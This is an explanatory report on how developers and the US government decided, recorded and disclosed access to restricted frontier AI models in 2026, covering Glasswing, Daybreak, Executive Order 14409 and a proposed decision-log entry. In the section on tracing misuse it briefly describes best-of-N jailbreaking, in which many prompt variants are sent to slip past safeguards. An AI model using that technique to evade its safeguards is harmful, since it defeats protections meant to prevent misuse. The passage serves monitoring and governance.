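# Records of Who Gets Access to Restricted Frontier AI Models

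## Restricted release and the records it creates

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Current ones write and run software, analyse long documents and work through large tasks with little supervision. Developers put most of their models on general sale. In a restricted release, the developer makes a model available only to chosen recipients, or only on special conditions. Developers usually do this because some skills can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people exploit them as well as repair them.

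On 9 November 2026 the US company Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic described the Mythos version of an earlier pair, launched in June, as the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Because the restriction applies to permissions, a useful record has to state which permissions a recipient got as well as which model.

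An access grant is a decision that lets a named person or organisation use a model in a stated way, under stated limits. Restricted release consists of such decisions, which ordinary sales rarely require. Somebody may later need to know the outcome of each decision, whether it still applies and what the recipient did with the access.

### Ways of reaching a model

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but most users never hold a copy. They type into a chat window and the developer's servers return an answer. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive output automatically. They can also buy access through a cloud reseller such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or use the model inside another firm's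 product. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, but the weights stay on a server the customer doesn't control.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. A provider that runs a model on its own machines can track accounts, limit requests and cut users off, but it has none of these controls over downloaded weights. A developer can still choose who may download them, but Solaiman judged such gating unreliable because recipients can lend their credentials, share a screen or send the files to others. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery,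 Bucknall and Simpson (2024) write that a publicly downloadable model can spread worldwide and that nobody can retract it. Download records therefore identify the first recipients but are little help in finding out who has a copy now.

Hosted access can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying selectively. It later restored both models. Suspension stops further use, but customers keep the output they have already received.

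A recipient's access level is how much it can do with a model, from sending queries to reading or changing the weights. Kembery and colleagues describe access by which part of the model is offered, how it may be used and which group gets it. Everyday labels such as "trusted partner" and "preview access" are much vaguer, and RUSI objects that they are political designations used in place of technical ones. A file that records a company only as a trusted partner doesn't show whether the company can query the model, fine-tune it or copy it.

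### From GPT-2 to 2026

Selective release began well before the current models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It held back the rest over fears of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine months that followed. OpenAI released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, at 1.5 billion, in November. By then it had found minimal evidence of misuse. Withholding the model had also become less useful, because outside researchers had replicated it and one group had published its copy.

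Four institutions studied GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied misuse by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied ways to detect the model's output. Partners signed a legal agreement, received a secure interface to the larger models, or both. The agreement limited each partner to uses approved specifically for it and prohibited sharing the model with anyone else. It also required partners to update OpenAI every four weeks and to send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. The agreement expired automatically when the evaluation period ended. OpenAI published the partners' names and a summary of these terms. In a footnote, it also thanked the candidates it had talked to but not reached an agreement with,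 without naming them.

Hosting models then made it much easier to restrict access. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its successor to GPT-2, through an API. Solaiman found that closed or limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially at large companies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the question of who should choose early recipients and proposed a neutral "staged release board". One worry behind the proposal was that outside auditors might expect to lose early access if they shared unflattering results.

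In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to organisations it had chosen itself. In June, US Executive Order 14409 added a voluntary government preview before any trusted partner gets access. Anthropic has since moved towards open applications, with published tiers and requirements for security work. RUSI sees more continuity than change between 2019 and 2026, and complains that no shared standard emerged in those years, so each company still sets its own terms.

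### One grant, three records

A grant of access can lead to three kinds of record. The decision log records each decision to grant, refuse, change or withdraw access, with its date and reasons. The access register lists who currently holds access and under what limits. The activity log is the technical record of what an account did with the model.

Under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, a hypothetical firm that tests other companies' defences by attacking them with permission could apply for Red Team Access, the tier for authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Its administrator would supply the firm's legal name, address and registration number, show photo identification, attest to security controls such as background checks on staff, and provide proof of a testing accreditation. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks. If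 the firm already qualifies for the lower tier, Defense Access, it gets that in the meantime. In that case, a decision log would hold two entries for the firm, some days apart, each with its own grounds.

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that, after an API customer is approved, an administrator must attach the grant to a workspace, a separate section of the firm's account, and add the approved users before anyone can use the model. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, including every administrator of the organisation. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until the number is back within the limit. The access register therefore changes whenever the firm adds or removes a tester, without a new decision by Anthropic.

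Once the testers start work, their prompts and the model's answers go into the activity log. From June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set a 30-day retention period for models of this class.

If a rival firm that was refused in the same month asks why this one was approved, only the decision log can help, because refused applicants don't appear in the other two records. The decision log isn't a reliable guide to who can use the model now, because it goes out of date and may be wrong from the start if the administrator never activated the grant. The activity log isn't either, because an account can have access without being used. Only the activity log shows what the testers asked for, but interpreting its entries requires the other two records. For example, a request for a working exploit is approved work under Red Team Access but may be a breach under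 Defense Access.

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) documents a gap between the grant of access and its use. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, held a 25-seat workspace under an academic access programme. University policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Eighteen days after submitting a request, Lavinda had received an automatic ticket but no substantive reply. The provider could count the workspace as awarded even though the university had not cleared the planned teamwork. This is a participant's account of a single case, so it shows that the gap can occur but not how often it does.

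### What the records are for

Tracing misuse usually starts with the activity log. Some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping prompts long enough to analyse them together. An investigator who has spotted such a pattern needs the register to link the account to an organisation, and the decision log to learn what that organisation was allowed to do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require this chain for access to the most capable systems, with identity checks, logging and revocation, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. The chain can still lead to the wrong person if credentials are stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our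 customers* (2026) reports misuse through stolen business credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

Quick withdrawal depends on the register, because one customer may reach the same model through its own workspaces, up to ten linked cloud accounts and another company's product, and whoever revokes the grant has to find them all. The register also determines how narrowly the developer can withdraw access. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but cutting off only those users would have required Anthropic to know the nationality of every individual user. End dates make some withdrawals automatic, as in the GPT-2 agreements, but programmes often omit them. Lavinda examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes and found no stated duration in six. Most of the ten provide ordinary credits or seats, so the finding is better evidence of administrative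 habit than of how access to the most sensitive models is managed.

Equal treatment matters because access gives firms a substantial advantage. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the large US firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms that could not join. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the others. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, had no access. Those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' software. Anthropic had not picked its partners at random, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain,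 but it is large enough that a refused applicant has reason to ask why.

Published criteria only partly show whether a company treats similar applicants alike. Kembery and colleagues call on companies to publish their criteria and make decisions transparently. The Cyber Verification Program lists the evidence it requests from each type of applicant, but warns that matching the description does not guarantee approval. Checking whether two firms with the same accreditation got the same answer requires comparing their entries in the decision log, including any refusals.

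Outsiders can use the same material to check a developer's claims about its own programme. If a company says a model went only to defenders, they need a list of recipients to check. If it says critics among its testers kept their access, they need a record of when and why access was withdrawn, which would also address the fear behind the staged release board. Missing names already limit research. Anthropic did not disclose the roughly 150 organisations it added to Glasswing on 2 June 2026, and Mosk ended the comparison with non-Chinese firms in May, before the expansion. With the names, a study could have separated the new recipients from the firms still waiting.

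### What they cost

The safeguards add work and delay. The firm in the example has to gather certificates and attest to controls before it can start, and small firms without a recognised accreditation must show more, including two certified testers and a recent client reference or test report. Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of demand. A university may then add its own review, as Lavinda's did. Delay is hardest on applicants with no compliance staff, so the process can favour large organisations even though it is meant to treat everyone alike.

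Privacy is a harder tradeoff, because an activity log may contain a customer's source code, patient data or unreleased research. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention, it stopped offering zero retention to business customers who wanted these models. In return, it promised that staff would read conversations only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's request, and that a tamper-proof log would record every such reading. By September it had softened the policy. It announced a system that keeps the data in cloud storage under the customer's control, and offered eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until the system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the system's public beta on 25 November. Customer-controlled storage keeps confidential material out of the developer's hands,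 but it also leaves the evidence with the customer, whose own conduct may be in question.

The decision log and the register are sensitive even if they contain no prompts. Application files for the Cyber Verification Program can contain passport details, the names of security team leaders, and test reports. The program's highest tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers. A leaked register would give an attacker a list of those teams and of the accounts most worth stealing.

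## Who decided access in 2026, and what they disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI made the main restricted releases of 2026. At first each company chose its own recipients, but from June the US government also took part in the decisions. The companies published their criteria in some detail, but they named few of the organisations they accepted and published almost nothing about those they turned down.

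### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders find flaws in important software before attackers did. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not name them. An outsider could identify about a fifth of the recipients from the launch announcement.

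Partners were to use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and published prices of $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million generated. Partners could use the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies both received the model and provided others with access to it.

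On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them by sector, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic said it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It had worked with the US government, among others, in the weeks before the expansion. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, so the number with working access may have been lower than 150 for some time.

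The stated reason explains why a water company's supplier might be on the list, but not why one supplier was chosen over another. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Many of them could presumably argue that an attack on their code would be catastrophic. The announcement gave no way to apply for a place in Glasswing or to object to being left out. Anthropic did promise further rounds, with priority for essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

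The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June then interrupted access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic restored access in stages. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page that also carries older announcements, records that a set of US organisations regained access first, "following the US government's approval". The export controls ended on 30 June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that Anthropic and the administration were continuing Glasswing together, and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. Either the government or Anthropic could now end a partner's access.

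Over the following months Anthropic moved from choosing partners to taking applications. In August it widened access to Mythos 5 and invited security teams to apply to the Cyber Verification Program. At that point the programme loosened safeguards only on the less restricted Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to follow, according to *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT). The same month Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists, and that it had enrolled the first participants. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the cyber programme's single level of access with three tiers and extended them to Mythos 5.1.

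Since November, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through the cyber programme or a parallel Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic publishes the price, now $8 and $40 per million tokens, and says it retains data for 30 days by default. It describes the recipients only as "a set of vetted organizations", without saying how many there are, and the product page doesn't cover refusals. More people can therefore find out how to qualify than in April, but outsiders know less about who has qualified. Customers who buy Claude through Microsoft's cloud must also open an Anthropic account, link their Microsoft subscription and apply through Anthropic.

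### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI took applications from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added higher tiers for applicants who could show that they were cyber defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. Daybreak, the family of security products and models that these access rules govern, followed in May. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was wary of exercising too much central control over which sectors took part. Anthropic, by contrast, had filled Glasswing by working out which sectors mattered most and inviting organisations from them.

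OpenAI also named more participants in *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June. It displayed the logos of 28 security and consulting firms, among them Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. The firms belong to a partner programme that lets them use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell. Their customers benefit from the model but aren't granted direct access to it, and OpenAI didn't list those customers. The company also announced Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union bodies such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA. It didn't specify which ministries or agencies in those countries would use the models, or at what level.

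In August OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and authorised attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests of a kind that standard safeguards usually stop, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test itself, but no plausible flaw in it could account for the whole gap, so knowing only that a company has Daybreak access reveals little about what it can do.

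The tiers have since become more complicated. Under the current rules on OpenAI's help page, Red makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. Blue has no effect on some general models unless the organisation also has Red. Even after approval, the standard safeguards apply until an owner of the customer's account turns on the reduced ones for particular users or projects.

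OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion favours applicants whose work reaches many others, such as security vendors, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures that ability or how much it counts. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form for companies, OpenAI asks for the organisation's identity, main contact, relationship with OpenAI and planned uses. Applicants must also agree to supply more information later if asked. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

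The limits on use are clearer. Customers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell access, pass it to outside users or build it into a product for their own customers. Firms that want to serve customers are directed to the partner programme. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told companies to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work. A company can now use one account for everything and confine Daybreak to its internal projects. This is easier for companies, but an approved organisation's name no longer identifies which of its traffic the approval covers.

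In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. OpenAI says some individuals have Red access as an exception, though it doesn't say how many or why.

### Refusals and withdrawals at OpenAI

An individual who fails OpenAI's verification has little recourse. The form may allow another attempt, but if the account remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks. People who lose access get a notice. Those who lost it because of a lapsed subscription or weak account security can fix the problem and apply again, but approval isn't guaranteed. Individual users now need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, and OpenAI can withdraw access from an account without one.

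Two users described problems getting or keeping access on OpenAI's community forum. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed the identity check run by the verification service Persona, but OpenAI's page still showed a message that it couldn't verify the applicant or that the account was ineligible. Support said it couldn't escalate the case or find out what was wrong. The same person had passed Anthropic's cyber verification immediately. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user lost existing access on 7 July because of a change of subscription plan. OpenAI's notice directed the user to support for any error, but support said the matter was outside its control.

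Two complaints are too few to establish how often this happens, but they match OpenAI's written policy, so the users had probably not just reached an unhelpful member of staff. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical issue in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from an undisclosed number of Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised and asked their holders to apply again. It judges those applications under current requirements and doesn't promise to restore access. A person could therefore lose approval because of OpenAI's error and then be rejected under a rule that didn't exist when they first applied.

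Companies have a clearer process because they can ask an account team about eligibility. But OpenAI's published instructions offer no way to have someone other than the original decision-maker reconsider a refusal on its merits.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI used a similar system for biology. GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for drug discovery and other life-science research, began in April 2026 as a preview for qualifying business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets out three principles for admission. An organisation must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have proper oversight to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

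OpenAI named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific as customers. It gave them as examples, with the words "and others", so the list shows only that these four took part. It also mentioned work with Los Alamos National Laboratory on designing proteins and catalysts.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* gives the current terms. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work such as reading literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research gives access to the more advanced models after an additional review. A staff member authorised to represent the organisation applies, verifies the organisation and describes the research. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation before anyone can start. Approval of one laboratory doesn't extend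 to the rest of its university. Use must be internal, and API access requires its own approval.

Applicants can track their requests online. To question a decision, they must follow the instructions in the decision notice, or contact support if the next step is unclear. That is more than a refused Daybreak applicant gets, but OpenAI doesn't publish what the notices contain, so outsiders can't tell whether they give reasons.

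### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, the same day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The Federal Register published the full text as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and nobody else can check whether a model is above the threshold.

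The second was a voluntary framework designed with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Public release may come later still, although press reports have often described the period as 30 days before public release. The developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access.

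That phrase is the order's only text on who picks the partners. The order gives two aims, to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but no selection criteria. It doesn't settle who prevails if the developer and the government disagree, and it doesn't require anyone to record reasons, publish the list or notify a candidate who fails. Under a general clause at the end, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so an organisation left off the list can't rely on it in court. The order comes closest to describing recipients in a separate part on cyber defence, which directs agencies to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

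Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a system anyway without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that because the scheme is voluntary, it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the government draws the definition too narrowly. It also warned that collecting model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

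### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The first test of the new arrangement came on 26 June, before the framework existed, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of launching it openly as planned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the government had asked for a limited preview and that the company had chosen trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request bad news.

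AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) went further, reporting that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. There were roughly 20 of them, and OpenAI hadn't publicly named any. If OpenAI merely notified the government of the names, the decision was OpenAI's alone, but if officials approved each name, they made a second decision, with its own grounds, that only the government could document. OpenAI's statement is the more direct evidence and doesn't mention approval. But the government had just taken a rival's models offline, so OpenAI was unlikely to give access to a customer officials objected to.

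OpenAI wrote that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, without a law, a process or oversight. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The preview lasted less than two weeks, which limits the harm to anyone left out, but the names of the 20 or so customers would still show what kind of organisation got access first.

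### Gold Eagle and the dispute over approval

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies and entities could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 17 July 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' AI releases.

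The official's denial and the account from CNBC's sources can both be true, although The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presented them as conflicting and sided with the sources. The official denied approving the decision to release a model at all, while CNBC's sources were describing the choice of who would receive it. The article added that the official had called companies' participation voluntary. That is also compatible with the sources' account, since a company could join a scheme voluntarily and then find that officials had a veto over its list of recipients.

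Gold Eagle's role in deciding access is the least well supported part of this account. According to CNBC, one source said the programme would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. Quartz (2026) repeated the claim with CNBC as its only source. The executive order instead has the clearinghouse coordinate scans for flaws, check the results, and prioritise the distribution of repairs. Another article in The Next Web also said that Gold Eagle finds vulnerabilities, while the separate review framework deals with models. Officials may have given the clearinghouse a role beyond the order, but no public document confirms it.

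The evidence that the government influenced particular lists is firmer than the evidence that it has held a standing power over every partner list since July, which comes from anonymous sources. Anthropic attributed the return of Mythos 5 in June to the government's approval, though export controls then in force made that approval necessary. The same month, OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. OpenAI's current instructions for Daybreak describe a review by OpenAI and no step involving the government. This is evidence against a general approval rule, although officials could have a say over access to the most advanced models without ordinary applicants knowing.

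Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the distinction between a request and an order has lost its meaning. He says no single step created a licensing system, but every request after the export controls on Anthropic carried an implicit threat. As a hypothetical example of the danger, he says the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Conner presents no evidence that this has happened, but the administration could not easily show that it hasn't, because the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them are both secret.

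### The framework nobody published

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. An official responded that the lack of classification didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Staff went through the document with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it and that companies without an invitation didn't know what it contained. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also reported that only a select group of companies would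 see the details.

Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people briefed at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who was using them. Officials from several parts of government would review the models, with no single office in charge.

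The logging requirement is the only reported part of the framework that concerns record-keeping. As reported, it applies to the government's review period, and the logs would record who opened a model and when, but not why one company later became a trusted partner and another did not. Because the framework is voluntary and unpublished, outsiders cannot confirm that the final text includes the requirement or that anyone follows it.

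Smaller developers objected to the secrecy. Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September, a coalition from the left and right asked for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed the August preview. Excluding open models partly answers that complaint, because their developers have no review to prepare for. A small company building a closed model has a stronger complaint, because it can't tell whether its next release will count as state-of-the-art, while its largest competitors have at least read the definition.

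### The trusted-partner list, September to December

By September, membership of the trusted-partner list was possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which also reported confusion outside the administration about the programme. The order had left developers and government to select the partners together. Hopeful firms that don't know how the list works can't tell whether to approach the developer or an agency, or what evidence either would want.

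Access for foreign recipients is even less certain. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. By then, Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries, and OpenAI had announced partnerships with six governments and the EU's agencies. In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, until the US had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The request concerned which government sees a model first, and doesn't establish that the UK would be barred after the US review.

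The White House framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner said it was unresolved which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. No public version of the framework or the list came to light in November or early December. Meanwhile, the companies' own programmes kept changing, with Mythos 5.2 open to applications from November and OpenAI due to withdraw the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in February 2027.

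The table shows the situation in early December 2026, based on what the companies and the government have published and on press reports.

| Programme | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Eleven launch partners; approximate totals for April and June; sectors, number of countries and the general ground for selection | The other partners' names from Anthropic; how many of the June group met the security requirements; which candidates it passed over |
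| Mythos 5.2 verification programmes | Who may apply, the cyber tiers and the evidence they require, prices and default data retention | How many organisations have access, their names, and the reasons for individual decisions |
| Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | Tiers and the models they unlock; review factors; banned uses; 28 partner firms and several partner governments | Total approvals and refusals; how OpenAI weighs the factors; the checks behind a failed verification; the partner firms' customers |
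| GPT-Rosalind | Three admission principles, two tiers, the application steps and a few customers | The full customer list, each customer's tier, and whether refusals come with reasons |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Its dates, its approximate size, and that the government requested the limit | The customers' names, why they were chosen, and whether officials rejected anyone |
| Federal review and trusted partners | The text of Executive Order 14409; anonymous accounts of the framework, including its logging requirement | The capability threshold, the framework's text, the models it covers, the partner list and the selection criteria |
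| Gold Eagle | The clearinghouse's duties under the order | Whether it has any say over who receives a model |

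## What an entry in the decision log should contain

The companies running the 2026 programmes tell applicants what to submit but say little about what their own staff record when they decide. No shared standard covers these records. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) concluded that decisions on access for outside evaluators "remain ad hoc", and that developers, evaluators and governments describe the same access in different words. The RUSI paper, which Google supported, draws on discussions with 39 experts.

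The 17-field entry described here is an illustration, not an existing standard. Some fields come from academic proposals and others from the 2026 disputes over access. Each field records something that someone may later need to know and couldn't learn from the other fields.

### Proposals behind the fields

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, proposed that AI companies adopt Responsible Access Policies, which would commit them in advance to a procedure for giving and withholding access. A company would test what a model can do under each style of access, such as chat or fine-tuning, and assess the needs and skills of each group of users. It would state when it would grant or revoke access, name who is accountable, and review its decisions as circumstances change. Kembery and Reed found that safety frameworks at the time lacked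 such procedures. OpenAI's, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted.

Kembery and Reed designed an Access Assessment Matrix to set out the results. Its four rows are groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Its four columns are styles of access: a chat interface, an API for queries, an API for fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. Each of the 16 cells gets one of three judgements: strong evidence shows that the access would be safe and highly beneficial, more research is needed, or the evidence suggests that the harms might outweigh the benefits. The values in their example are hypothetical.

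The matrix sets a default for a whole group, so it can't explain why a company accepted one trusted partner and turned down another. The paper's advice on documentation is more useful for that. When a company opens a style of access to a group, the paper suggests a long report covering the tests, the risks and benefits, and what would change the decision. A log entry can cover the same points for one applicant in a few lines.

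The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. To address this, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time to study it, and defines three levels of access.

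| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries, including to versions without training to refuse harmful requests; read the model's reasoning; turn safety filters on and off | The model's standing instructions, broad facts about training data, general statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
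| AL2 | Everything in AL1; fine-tune on their own data; change how the model selects its next word; see the probabilities behind its choices and the safety filters' responses | Also the model's tool connections and settings, and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2; view and change the model's internal activity; set their own objective for fine-tuning; examine the safety filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, and rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

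Even AL1 includes versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests, so access at a low level can still be risky. This makes the levels a poor fit for ordinary customers. A company with OpenAI's Daybreak Red access sends queries as other customers do, but can use a model that completes most requests that standard safeguards block.

The labels' meanings also vary between papers. Hurel and colleagues adopted AL1 to AL3 four months later but moved some of the contents, placing the model's raw reasoning and its standing instructions at AL2. Two companies could therefore both write "AL1" in their logs and mean different things. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research asks for a minimum package that matches none of the levels. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, it combines raw reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards (AL1), fine-tuning (AL2) and access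 to the model's internal activity (AL3).

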